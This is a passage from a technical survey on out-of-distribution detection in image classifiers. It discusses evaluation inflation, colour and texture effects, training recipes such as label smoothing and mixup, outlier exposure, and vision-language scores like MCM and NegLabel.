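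Lee and Kang used the five OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark (SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) and 11 ImageNet networks. Under the usual protocol, a detector tested on Textures is also fitted on Textures. Under the hold-out protocol, it is fitted on the other four sets. The test images and the ID images stay the same, so the difference in AUROC, which they call the inflation, measures how much fitting on Textures raised the detector's score.

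They needed a baseline that uses no OOD data at all. If $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to the mean of class $c$, computed on features scaled to length 1, their baseline VarRatio is, with the sign chosen so that higher means more likely ID,

$$S(x) = \log \operatorname{Var}_c(d_c) - \log \min_c d_c$$

An image scores high if it is close to one class and its distances to the 1,000 classes vary widely.

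| Detector | Fitted on the same OOD set | Fitted on the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no fitting | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| One constant, chosen on a validation set | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Linear combination of 13 scores | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Linear classifier on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% |

The linear classifier seems to improve on VarRatio by 9.8 points, but the gain falls to 2.5 points on a dataset it was not fitted on. Its FPR@95 is 5.0% under the usual protocol and 35.3% under the hold-out protocol. In the same experiment on CIFAR-100, the classifier's held-out AUROC was 74.7%, below VarRatio's 80.8%, so fitting made detection worse. A linear probe trained and tested on the same OOD source has the same weakness.

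The number of weights did not explain the inflation. Lee and Kang fitted detectors to an image's distances from the 1,000 classes, first in class order and then sorted by size. Both lists contain the same numbers, but sorting removes the information about which class each distance belongs to. Inflation averaged 8.3 points with the distances in class order and 3.1 with them sorted, and it was higher in class order on all 11 networks. With class order, a detector fitted on plants might learn that images close to "daisy" are OOD, which would not help it detect textures.

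A formula for linear detectors makes the reason clearer. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average ID image to the average image of OOD set $t$, and $\theta_t$ the angle between that displacement and the average displacement of the other sets. If $d'$ is the separation between ID and OOD scores in units of their spread, then

$$d'_{\text{same set}} - d'_{\text{other sets}} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

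Suppose the displacement has length 2. A detector fitted and tested on the same set then gets $d' = 2$, an AUROC of 92%. Inputs that hide class identity had an average cosine of 0.91, which would give a held-out $d'$ of 1.82 and an AUROC of 90%. Inputs that reveal class identity had an average cosine of 0.42, which would reduce the held-out $d'$ to 0.84 and the AUROC to 72%. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.97.

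Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set caused no inflation, so the common practice of tuning one setting this way looks safe. (For ImageNet the validation set is OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test sets, but that should make inflation more likely, not less.)

"Dataset identity" includes classes as well as appearance. Plants and textures differ in both, and the sorting experiment suggests that much of what the detectors learned was which training classes the OOD images resembled. The hold-out protocol can therefore show that a gain is specific to one dataset, but not whether style or content produced it. The inflation was still shrinking as Lee and Kang added more datasets to fit on, so it might be smaller with a much more varied collection.

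### Editing one property of an image

Counterfactual editing avoids differences between datasets by changing only one property of an image and scoring the image again. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* to study how colour affects 40 detection methods.

The main test used photographs of skin lesions. The classifiers trained on pictures without pen marks, rulers or colour charts, and the detectors then had to flag pictures containing such artefacts. The detectors did better when the artefact resembled a lesion, contrary to what one might expect. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

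That comparison alone doesn't prove that colour is the cause, since pictures with red ink may differ from those with black ink in other ways. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts in existing photographs. Painting the reddish and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%. Painting the other charts in the average lesion colour raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. Both changes are small but in the expected direction. They confirm that colour matters for the charts, but they don't show how much it contributes to the far larger gap for ink.

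In a second experiment, Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the chest X-rays used for training and trained new classifiers. Hearts appear bright in the original X-rays, and detectors had been better at flagging small bright squares added to the images than dark ones, with an average gap of 6.3 AUROC points between the brightest and darkest squares. After the edit, dark squares were easier to detect, by 4.3 points. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on the region the classifier has to examine, because nothing else in the training images had changed.

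The gap between similar and dissimilar artefacts averaged 7.1 points for methods based on hidden-layer features and 1.5 points for methods based mainly on the classifier's output. The proposed reason is that colour varies a lot within the training data, and methods such as the Mahalanobis distance give little weight to directions with high variance, so a very unusual colour can add little to the distance. When Anthony and colleagues removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, the gap narrowed for several feature-based methods.

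The study's numbers don't transfer to ImageNet because it used medical and industrial images with a few classes and a region of interest of fairly constant colour, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes have no colour in common. The study also left out CLIP-type models. Most of its artefacts were covariate shifts, which don't change the class, so a detector that judges by class should accept a lesion with ink beside it. The result also doesn't imply that close classes are easy to detect. The artefact appeared alongside the familiar object, whereas a black-footed cat appears instead of a lynx and has many of the features used to recognise one.

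The editing method carries over to ImageNet, and the explanation may too. If colour lies mostly in high-variance directions there too, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM may be poor at rejecting a tiled wall that differs from a honeycomb mainly in colour. Recolouring the wall and scoring it again would test this.

### Diagnosing one false acceptance

Suppose a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a black-footed cat "lynx". Its energy score is 14 and the threshold is 10, so the detector accepts it. The spotted coat may be the reason, or the animal's face and build, or the acceptance may not be an error at all. (The scores and rates in this example are invented.)

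The first step is to search the whole picture for an ID object. A reverse image search and a list of the closest training classes help, as they did for Rozumnyi and colleagues. If the animal turns out to be a lynx, the benchmark label is wrong and the detector was right. If there is a chain-link fence in the background, the picture is contaminated, because "chainlink fence" is an ImageNet class. Painting over the fence and rescoring the picture tests whether the fence caused the high score. If the score stays near 14, the cat is probably responsible. If nobody can confidently identify the animal, the diagnosis has to stop here, because there is no way to tell whether the detector made a mistake.

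The next test is to find the training images whose penultimate features are most similar to those of the test image. If they show lynxes in many poses and settings, that suggests a resemblance between the classes. A mixture of leopards, jaguars and other spotted things suggests the coat, and pictures that share only a zoo enclosure suggest the background. One of the neighbours may be a black-footed cat labelled "lynx", in which case wrong training labels may be the cause. Often the neighbours will be spotted lynxes in similar poses, which could be explained by either class resemblance or coat texture.

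Editing the picture can help separate the two failures. One copy has its tiles shuffled to disrupt the shape, and another has the coat blurred but not the face or outline. Both edits make the picture look unusual, and the ostrich and the untrained networks show that an unusual appearance alone can change a score. Applying the same edits to photographs of real lynxes provides a control for this effect.

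| | Original | Tiles shuffled | Coat blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed cat | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| Average of 50 lynxes | 15 | 13 | 13 |

An edit that lowers the cat's and the lynxes' scores equally doesn't show what is special to the cat. Shuffling lowers both scores by 2, so the arrangement of parts seems no more important for this cat than for lynxes. Blurring the coat lowers the cat's score by 5 and the lynxes' by only 2. The cat's score evidently depends more on its coat, and the detector would have rejected the cat without the pattern. If the blurred cat had scored 12, the coat would not have been necessary for the acceptance, but it might still have been sufficient. The coat is sufficient if a crop showing only the coat scores above 10 and coat crops from real lynxes score about the same.

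The next test rescores the original picture twice, once with a different kind of detector and once with a different network. If the nearest-neighbour score rejects the picture on the same ResNet-50, its features differ from those of training images in some way that the energy score doesn't detect. If a detector on a stronger network rejects it, the picture contains usable evidence that the ResNet-50 didn't use. Neither result shows that the picture was rejected for the right reason, because the new detector may be responding to the framing or the lighting.

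Comparing activations across layers can suggest why a detector rejected the picture. Wang, Vaze and Han found that, in a small network trained on part of CIFAR-10, new classes produced nearly the same early activations as ID images and differed only in later layers, while some datasets with very different image statistics already differed in the early layers. If the picture differs from lynx photographs only in late layers, the rejection is more likely to reflect its class. An early difference is not conclusive, though, because this is a tendency found in a small network.

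The last step is to compare error rates by class, because no test on one picture can show that a cause is general. This involves collecting 100 photographs each of black-footed cats, sand cats (small wild cats with a mostly plain coat) and spotted fabrics, checking them for ID objects, and counting how many of each the detector accepts.

| Black-footed cats | Sand cats | Spotted fabrics | Most likely explanation |
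|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 10% | Semantic overlap: a similar build is enough |
| 60% | 15% | 55% | Texture bias: a spotted surface is enough |
| 60% | 20% | 10% | The coat and the build contribute together |
| 60% | 55% | 55% | Either is enough, or the detector accepts nearly everything |

Testing a group of unrelated objects as well would help interpret the last row. If the detector accepts about half of those too, the problem isn't specific to cats or spots. Recording the predicted labels also helps, because sand cats accepted as "Egyptian cat" resemble a different training class and provide less evidence about the lynx.

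With 100 photographs per group, each rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so two rates need to differ by about 14 points to be convincingly different. Photographs selected because a model or an annotator confused them with a training class are also unsuitable, since that selection alone may make all the rates high. This rules out Fi-ImageNet-1K, which also has too few photographs per class.

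## Changing the training to reduce the failures

Training ResNet-50 to use shape has not improved its OOD detection on average, although a network that relied less on texture should be less likely to accept a tiled wall as a honeycomb. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 versions of ResNet-50, including several shape-oriented ones, and none of the shape-oriented ones had a higher average AUROC than the ordinary version.

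### Networks trained to use shape

The 56 networks share one architecture and 1,000 classes but differ in their training recipes, none of which was designed for OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each network, using eight OOD sets: SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as a faulty sensor.

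Some networks were trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted photographs described earlier. Others were trained on images that combine the shape of one training picture with the texture of another. The label for such an image was the class of its shape, its texture, or a mixture of both. The table gives Krumpl and colleagues' averages over all detectors and OOD sets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR@95 |
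|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| Stylized images only | 60.2% | 84.7% | 47.2% |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 76.7% | 88.6% | 44.8% |
| The same, then ordinary images only | 74.7% | 88.3% | 44.0% |
| Combined images, shape label | 76.3% | 88.3% | 44.7% |
| Combined images, both labels | 76.9% | 87.7% | 46.0% |
| Combined images, texture label | 75.3% | 89.0% | 41.5% |

The network that learned to name the texture was the best of the six variants at out-of-distribution detection, and it did about as well as the ordinary network. If texture bias caused a large share of all detection errors, the texture-naming network should have done worst.

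Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. The study also includes four networks trained on images with tiny alterations or none, so they are nearly repeats of ordinary training. Their AUROCs ranged from 88.4% to 88.9%. Only the network trained on stylized images alone clearly scored outside that range, though the one trained with both labels may have too.

The averages could also hide a gain on patterns. Textures is only one of the eight sets, two others cover close classes, and the table gives each network's average across all eight. If adding stylized images had raised the AUROC on Textures by 4 points, an average loss of 1.1 points on the other seven sets would still produce the observed drop from 89.1% to 88.6%. The comparison is good evidence against a broad benefit from shape training, but it doesn't show whether such training helps with tiled walls or black-footed cats.

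The result for the network trained only on stylized images is harder to interpret. It lost 16 points of accuracy but still had an AUROC of 84.7%. Two networks trained adversarially, on images altered to mislead them, had slightly higher accuracy (63% and 64%) but an AUROC of only about 80%. Shape training may have a benefit that the loss of accuracy hides, or adversarial training may be unusually bad for detection.

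Lowering texture bias may not reduce these failures much. Texture often helps a detector reject an image. For example, a network that ignored coats would lose one of the best clues that a plain-coated sand cat is not a lynx. Training on stylized images also barely improved the recognition of overall shape in Doshi and colleagues' anagram tests.

### More accurate classifiers, worse detectors

Across the 56 networks, detection improves with accuracy up to the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50, then gets slightly worse. Krumpl and colleagues report a rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC of 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. The two trends nearly cancel, so the correlation over the whole range is 0.04.

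Adversarially trained networks account for most of the rise. The least accurate of them has an accuracy of 54.6% and an AUROC of 70.6%. The most accurate network overall uses a recent training recipe from TorchVision, a widely used library of image models. Its accuracy is 80.9%, but its AUROC is only 74.3%.

A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, so higher accuracy is probably not harmful in itself. Another network with an accuracy of 79.9% had an AUROC of 86.7%. The particular training recipe seems to matter much more. Only two of the 55 alternatives, AutoAugment (89.5%) and AugMix (89.7%), had a higher average AUROC than ordinary training. Both train on randomly altered copies of each image.

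Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, are more positive, concluding that such alterations, including the stylized images, help OOD detection. The two studies use different OOD sets and different collections of detectors, which may explain the disagreement. In both, the reported benefit is for detection in general, not for patterns or close classes.

Accuracy and detection rose together almost perfectly in the earlier comparison within the ResNet family, but those networks differed in size, and a larger network may do better at both tasks because of its size. Krumpl and colleagues held size constant, so their result is a better guide to the effect of training. They also tested four versions of ViT-B/16, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection.

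The best detector also depends on the training recipe. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing the energy score, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied a lot between networks. The Gram score was more stable, with an AUROC on average only 1.7 points lower than on the ordinary ResNet-50.

### How label smoothing and mixup shrink the gap

Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, looked for the part of the TorchVision recipe that harms detection. They trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes several times, adding one ingredient of the recipe each time. The table shows the resulting AUROCs for two scores.

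| Added to ordinary training | Maximum logit, near-OOD | Maximum logit, far-OOD | Nearest neighbours, near-OOD | Nearest neighbours, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 91.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Random erasing | 82.6% | 90.9% | 81.2% | 90.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 82.4% | 91.2% | 81.1% | 90.4% |
| Mixup | 82.5% | 90.5% | 81.4% | 90.8% |
| Label smoothing | 80.7% | 87.3% | 81.4% | 91.1% |
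| CutMix | 78.7% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 89.8% |

Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment applies one random change, such as a shift in brightness. Both leave the label unchanged and have little effect on the maximum logit's AUROC. The harmful techniques are those that also change the label.

Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one. With the usual setting of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the correct class gets a target of 90.01% and every other class gets 0.01%. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by

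$$\log\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1$$

In ordinary training, increasing the correct logit's lead always lowers the loss, although by very little once the lead is large. With label smoothing, increasing the lead beyond 9.1 raises the loss, so training pushes it back down.

Mixup overlays two training images and mixes their labels in the same proportions. For an image that is 70% lynx and 30% teapot, the loss is lowest when the logit for "lynx" exceeds the logit for "teapot" by log(0.7/0.3), or only 0.85. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area. Both methods train the network to make less confident predictions. Stronger mixing does more harm to detection. When Xiong and colleagues increased the strength of mixup from 0.2 to 10, the average AUROC fell from 86.5% to 81.8%.

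Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup lower the maximum logit by a larger percentage for ID images than for OOD ones. This harms detection in a way that an equal drop for all images would not. The drop is probably larger for ID images because the network would otherwise have given them the largest logits, which the softened targets discourage most.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that an unequal reduction of this kind lowers the AUROC. Let $r_i$ be the relative reduction for ID images and $r_o$ the smaller one for OOD images. If these reductions are the same for every image in each group, an OOD image now scores above an ID image whenever its original logit was more than this fraction of the ID image's:

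$$\frac{1-r_i}{1-r_o} = 1 - \frac{r_i-r_o}{1-r_o}$$

Suppose a lynx had a maximum logit of 20 and a houseplant had 16. If training lowers the lynx's logit by 40% and the houseplant's by 20%, the new logits are 12 and 12.8, so the order reverses. With these reductions, the order reverses whenever the houseplant's original logit is more than 75% of the lynx's (0.6/0.8), and here it is 80%. If both had fallen by 40%, the lynx's logit would still be higher, at 12 against 9.6.

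The nearest-neighbour columns show that most of the loss in detection performance comes from the logits. Label smoothing reduced performance on far-OOD images by 3.9 points with the maximum logit and by only 0.4 with the nearest-neighbour score. The features still contain most of the information needed for detection, but the last layer uses it less effectively.

### Repairing the logits

If the features are mostly intact, replacing the last layer should recover much of the lost performance. Xiong and colleagues' method for this, AugDelete, runs the training images through the network once, stores their penultimate features, and retrains only the last layer on them without label smoothing or mixup. A tenth of the training images is enough for most of the improvement.

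Their second method, AugRevise, changes the training of the whole network. It drops label smoothing and treats mixed images as substitutes for OOD images. This is reasonable because, as the mixture approaches half and half, the maximum logit becomes less able to distinguish mixed images from OOD ones. The loss adds three terms: the usual loss on ordinary images, the mixup loss on mixed images, and a term that separates the two. For an ordinary image $x$ and a mixed image $x_{\text{mix}}$, the third term is

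$$L_{\text{sep}} = -(1-P_\lambda)\log(1-P) - P_\lambda \log P$$

$$P = \frac{\sum_c e^{f_c(x_{\text{mix}})}}{\sum_c e^{f_c(x)} + \sum_c e^{f_c(x_{\text{mix}})}} \qquad\qquad P_\lambda = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

Here $m$ is the larger of the two mixing proportions. The term is smallest when $P = P_\lambda$, which happens when the ordinary image's energy score is higher by $\log(1/m)$. This difference is 0.69 for an equal mixture and 0.11 for a 90:10 mixture. Xiong and colleagues describe the target as a ratio between logits, but the printed formula sets a difference between energy scores. After this training, AugRevise also retrains the last layer, as AugDelete does.

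The next table shows results for the maximum logit with ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet-1K, as reported by Xiong and colleagues.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | FPR@95, near-OOD | FPR@95, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 76.2% | 76.5% | 89.6% | 67.8% | 38.2% |
| New recipe | 80.9% | 69.2% | 76.5% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| New recipe, then AugDelete | 80.3% | 78.7% | 87.5% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
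| New recipe, then brief AugRevise | 79.9% | 79.3% | 89.9% | 66.2% | 41.9% |
| AugRevise from the start | 77.7% | 79.2% | 90.3% | 62.4% | 35.7% |

AugDelete recovers most of the detection performance that the new recipe lost, but lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. Training for ten more epochs (passes through the training images) with AugRevise brings detection rates close to the old recipe's or improves on them, and keeps most of the new recipe's extra accuracy. AugDelete also works on transformers. With a ViT-B/16, it lowered the far-OOD FPR@95 from 79.2% to 30.3%.

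With the energy score, the new ResNet-50 had a far-OOD AUROC of 51.4%, practically chance, and AugDelete raised it to 86.8%. A user who cannot retrain anything can switch to the nearest-neighbour score, which reached 89.1% on the same unrepaired network. But its AUROC was only 70.8% on near-OOD images, where AugDelete with the maximum logit did much better.

AugRevise's gain over the old recipe is much smaller than its gain over the new one. Changing the detector helps about as much as retraining. NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to nearby training images, had an average AUROC of 86.7% on the old network, compared with 84.8% for the maximum logit on the AugRevise network. Xiong and colleagues combined NNGuide with AugRevise and got 87.2%, half a point more than NNGuide alone.

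For close classes, AugRevise lowers the FPR@95 from 67.8% to 62.4%, so a ResNet-50 trained this way still accepts more than half of these images as in-distribution. The far-OOD results combine Textures with plants and everyday photographs, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the texture images.

### Labels that include the texture

Another approach is to change what the labels require the network to notice. Chung and Park, in *Shape Prior is Not All You Need*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They added a copy of each photograph repainted in an artistic style and labelled the combined collection in three ways:

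- by object, with 10 classes such as "airplane"
- by texture, with 2 classes, "natural" and "artistic"
- by both, with 20 classes such as "natural airplane" and "artistic airplane"

The 20-class network has to use both shape and texture, because neither alone identifies the label. Ignoring the texture part of its answer gives an ordinary object prediction. Chung and Park repeated the experiment with three artistic styles. Their OOD images came from CIFAR-100, which has other object classes, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the two OOD sets and three styles.

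| Labels | Ordinary OOD images | OOD images in the training style |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 75.8% | 70.8% |
| Texture | 50.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 73.4% | 78.9% |

The finer labels helped in all six comparisons with repainted OOD images, but they did worse than object labels in four of the six comparisons with ordinary OOD images. Chung and Park suggest that the 20-class network fits its training images too closely and generalises less well to other images.

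The gain on repainted images is relevant to texture bias because those images combine a texture the network saw in training with an object it didn't, much like a tiled wall with a honeycomb's surface. Requiring the network to match texture and object together may make a familiar surface alone less likely to produce a high score. But the OOD images had exactly the same artistic style as the training images, so the benefit might not extend to new kinds of surfaces.

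It is less clear that a better balance between shape and texture caused the gain. Chung and Park measured how strongly each of the three networks' features encode the two cues. For all three styles, the network with finer labels had the second-largest difference between the two measurements, so it was never the most balanced. For two of the styles, the network trained on object labels relied on texture the most, although its labels contained no information about texture.

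Chung and Park did not test the method on ImageNet. Repainting would supply texture labels automatically, but it would double the number of classes to 2,000. It also would not provide examples of bathroom tiles labeled "not a honeycomb". For close classes, finer labels would have to divide animals by species, and someone would have to collect and check those labels.

### Separating the object from its surface and surroundings

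Some methods aim to keep a detector from using one cue as a substitute for another. In 2022, Moon and colleagues proposed modeling texture and semantics separately, then combining the results. A detector could then reject an image of a tiled wall for its content, even if the texture looks familiar. This works only if the semantic part does not rely on texture. It also doesn't add the missing features that would distinguish a black-footed cat from a lynx.

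Segmentation cuts the object out of its background before the network classifies it. The white-background experiments by Wolff and Wolff suggest that this would considerably reduce the influence of texture. The effect on OOD detection could be much smaller, because a tiled wall that fills the frame has no background to remove, and cutting out a black-footed cat leaves its spotted coat in place.

The co-occurrence method of Dai and colleagues uses the surroundings instead of removing them. It checks whether the objects in a picture normally appear together, which can expose an unfamiliar object beside a familiar one. This check is less useful for a picture of a single wild cat in dry grass, because a lynx could appear in the same setting. The method therefore seems better suited to unusual combinations of objects than to similar classes shown alone.

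### Outlier exposure

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to learn what separates its classes from everything else. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, supplies one by adding images from other classes to the training data. The network learns to classify ID images as usual and to give each outlier the same probability for every class. With $C$ classes and a weight $\mu$, the loss is

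$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\mu}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c(x_{\text{out}})$$

where $y$ is the correct class of the ID image $x$, and $x_{\text{out}}$ is an outlier. Suppose a network with three classes gives an outlier probabilities of 94%, 5% and 1%. Before weighting, the second term is 2.55. It falls to its minimum of 1.10 when all three probabilities are equal.

Outlier exposure changes which features are worth learning. In the earlier example with cats, trucks and airplanes, fur alone identified the cats. If the outliers include dogs, fur is no longer enough, and muzzle length becomes useful for telling the two apart. Outlier exposure can therefore supply information that a new scoring rule could not recover.

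But the network learns only what it needs to reject these particular outliers. If they are all houseplants and skyscrapers, fur is enough to separate cats from them, and training doesn't push the network to learn about muzzles. It may become very good at rejecting buildings and still accept dogs. This is the main objection to the method, and Li and colleagues' experiment with keyboards and porcupines, described earlier, supports it.

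A benchmark can hide the problem if its training outliers share classes with its test outliers. Detection then becomes ordinary supervised classification, since the network has already seen labelled examples of what it has to reject. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that the benchmark's first version allowed this overlap. The new version requires the two groups to have different classes. For the 200-class version of ImageNet, it takes the training outliers from the other 800 ImageNet classes.

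The outlier classes used in training can be similar to those used in testing even when none are shared. For example, a network could train on one species of wild cat as an outlier and then be tested on a closely related species. The result would be useful to someone who expects wild cats, but it would be little evidence of how well the network detects unfamiliar fish.

OpenOOD v1.5 supplies no training outliers for the full ImageNet-1K, so a user would have to find images outside its 1,000 varied classes and keep them separate from the test classes. ImageNet-21K is an obvious source, but SSB-hard and several other test sets come from it. The contamination described earlier would also affect training, because an unnoticed German shepherd among the outliers would teach the network to reject a class it should accept.

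Wang, Vaze and Han found that outlier exposure did best on the usual small benchmarks but struggled in their large-scale tests. One likely reason is that a modest set of outliers can cover much of the range of images that resemble ten classes, but that range is far wider with 1,000 classes.

Supporters can reply that perfect coverage isn't necessary. In the ImageNet tests, Lee and Kang's linear classifier beat the baseline on OOD sets it wasn't trained on, though they fitted it to fixed features, so this is only indirect evidence about training a whole network. Users may also know roughly which outliers to expect. The operator of a wildlife camera can collect pictures of local species that the classifier doesn't cover, and it then helps that the training outliers resemble the test outliers. The objection is much stronger against claims that the method detects unknown classes in general.

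### Outliers made from training images

Another approach is to create the outliers from ID data, which avoids guessing which OOD images will appear. AugRevise does this with mixed images. Virtual outlier synthesis (Du et al., 2022) fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, samples points from the low-probability edges of that distribution, and trains the network to give them low scores.

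In the two-feature example, where cats average 9 for fur and 0 for wheels, a virtual outlier might lie at 6 and 0, or at 9 and 3. The dog lies at 9.5 and 0, well inside the cat distribution, so the method would not place outliers there. Outliers there would also teach the network to reject cats. Virtual outliers can tighten the boundary around a known class, but they contain no information about muzzles.

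NPOS, a later method from Tao and colleagues, doesn't assume a normal distribution. It finds training images whose features lie far from their neighbours and creates outliers around them. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues on 200 ImageNet classes, NPOS with the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 86.9% and an FPR@95 of 41.9%, compared with 86.5% and 44.7% for ordinary training.

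MOS, from Huang and Li, divides the ID classes into groups and adds an "others" class to each group, using real images from the remaining groups as examples of it. An image that every group assigns to "others" is probably OOD. On the full ImageNet-1K, MOS reached an average AUROC of 77.8%, below the 83.0% of the maximum logit with ordinary training. Lynx images can be used to train the vehicle group to reject non-vehicles, but no ID image can be used to train the cat group to reject a black-footed cat, unless the training set contains a mislabeled one.

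## Using text labels to reject close classes

A vision-language model (VLM) such as CLIP can compare a picture with any class name, even if the user has no images of that class. A detector can then reject a picture if some other name fits it better than any of the 1,000 ImageNet names. For example, photographs of lynxes don't show what a black-footed cat looks like, but the name "black-footed cat" may be enough for a VLM that has already learned what it means.

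### Comparing an image with the class names

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder learned from 400 million captioned pictures. Training pulled each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, one puts each class name into a template, such as "this is a photo of a lynx", and computes the cosine similarity between the image vector $v(x)$ and the text vector $t_c$:

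$$s_c(x) = \frac{v(x)^\top t_c}{\lVert v(x)\rVert\,\lVert t_c\rVert}$$

The name with the highest similarity is the prediction. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned the similarities into an OOD score called maximum concept matching (MCM):

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

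Here $K$ is the number of ID classes and $\tau$ is the temperature. A lower temperature amplifies differences between similarities. MCM needs the list of class names but no training images.

MCM is MSP applied to similarities, and for CLIP the softmax is a clear improvement. With a ViT-B/16 image encoder, MCM accepted an average of 42.7% of the images in iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, while the highest similarity without a softmax accepted 69.1%. Ming and colleagues explain that an OOD image tends to be about equally similar to all the names, whereas one name usually stands out for an ID image. At their temperature of 1, the score is approximately, as De la Jara and colleagues show,

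$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\Big(\max_c s_c(x) - \operatorname{mean}_c s_c(x)\Big)$$

so it ranks images by how far the best name exceeds the average one.

A black-footed cat can easily pass this test. Suppose its similarity is 0.30 to "lynx", 0.25 to "Egyptian cat" and 0.15 to the average ImageNet name. "Lynx" is then 0.15 above the average, as it might be for a real lynx, and no other name in the set is a better match. MCM accepted 79.7% of the 655 OOD images in Fi-ImageNet-1K, averaged over eight VLMs.

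### Adding names of other classes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added such names. Their score, NegLabel, compares the image with the ID names and with $M$ negative labels, which are names outside the training classes. If $n_m(x)$ is the similarity to negative label $m$, the score is the ID names' share of the total:

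$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{s_c(x)/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{n_m(x)/\tau}}$$

The usual temperature is 0.01. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "lynx" and the other ID names are too dissimilar to matter. With one remote negative label at 0.20, the score is

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{20}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10}} \approx 0.99995$$

If the negative label is instead "black-footed cat", at 0.31, the score is

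$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{31}} = \frac{1}{1+e} \approx 0.27$$

Each difference of 0.01 in similarity multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An image of a lynx with a similarity of 0.31 to "lynx" and 0.29 to "black-footed cat" would score 0.88. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the lynx and reject a black-footed cat, but only if the model gives the correct name the higher similarity for each image, and the margins are small.

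NegLabel's standard vocabulary would probably not include "black-footed cat". The method starts with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet and keeps the 10,000 furthest from the ID names. A candidate's distance is the 5th percentile of its distances to all the ID names, which with 1,000 names is roughly its distance to the 50th-closest. ImageNet has well over 50 animal classes, so the method would rank a wild cat as close and discard it.

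Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of remote words with a counting argument. Suppose each of 10,000 words matches an ID image with a probability of 1% and a remote OOD image with a probability of 2%. If the matches are independent, the ID image matches about 100 words and the OOD image about 200, with standard deviations of 10 and 14, so the two groups hardly overlap. But an OOD black-footed cat matches words such as "chapel" about as often as an ID lynx does. If the cat's probability is 1.01%, it matches 101 words on average, only one more than the lynx, and this difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of 10.

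Adding words doesn't always help, even with images far from the ID classes. The average FPR@95 on the same four OOD sets rose from 25.4% with 10,000 words to 31.7% with 50,000, because the added words are closer to the ID names. Using only the 100 words furthest from the ID names gave an AUROC of 53.2%, compared with 90.3% for 100 random words, apparently because the furthest words resemble neither ID nor OOD images.

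NegLabel also divides the negative labels into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the results. This reduces the effect of a chance resemblance between an ID image and a negative label. If a lynx image has a similarity of 0.31 to one wrong label, its score is 0.27 in that label's group, but its average stays at about 0.99. Averaging also dilutes correct matches, so an image of a black-footed cat would average about 0.99 too if its name appeared in one group.

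On the four OOD sets, NegLabel's average false positive rate was 25.4%, compared with 43.9% for MCM. NegLabel is also less affected by changes of style. When the ID images were ImageNet-R's cartoons and paintings, its rate was 20.6% and MCM's was 76.7%. One reason may be that NegLabel adds up the scores for all the ID names, so a drawing that could be either a husky or a malamute still gets a high score.

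### Which names help with close classes

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested how much the choice of negative labels matters on their 655 images by trying several vocabularies with the same models and ID names. The table shows the FPR@95 for the weakest and strongest of the eight VLMs and the average over all eight.

| Negative labels | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 87.0% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
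| 5,000 remote WordNet words | 80.2% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| 500 classes from EOE | 79.7% | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| About 19,600 siblings of the ID classes | 73.4% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| WordNet words and siblings | 71.7% | 51.2% | 58.8% |
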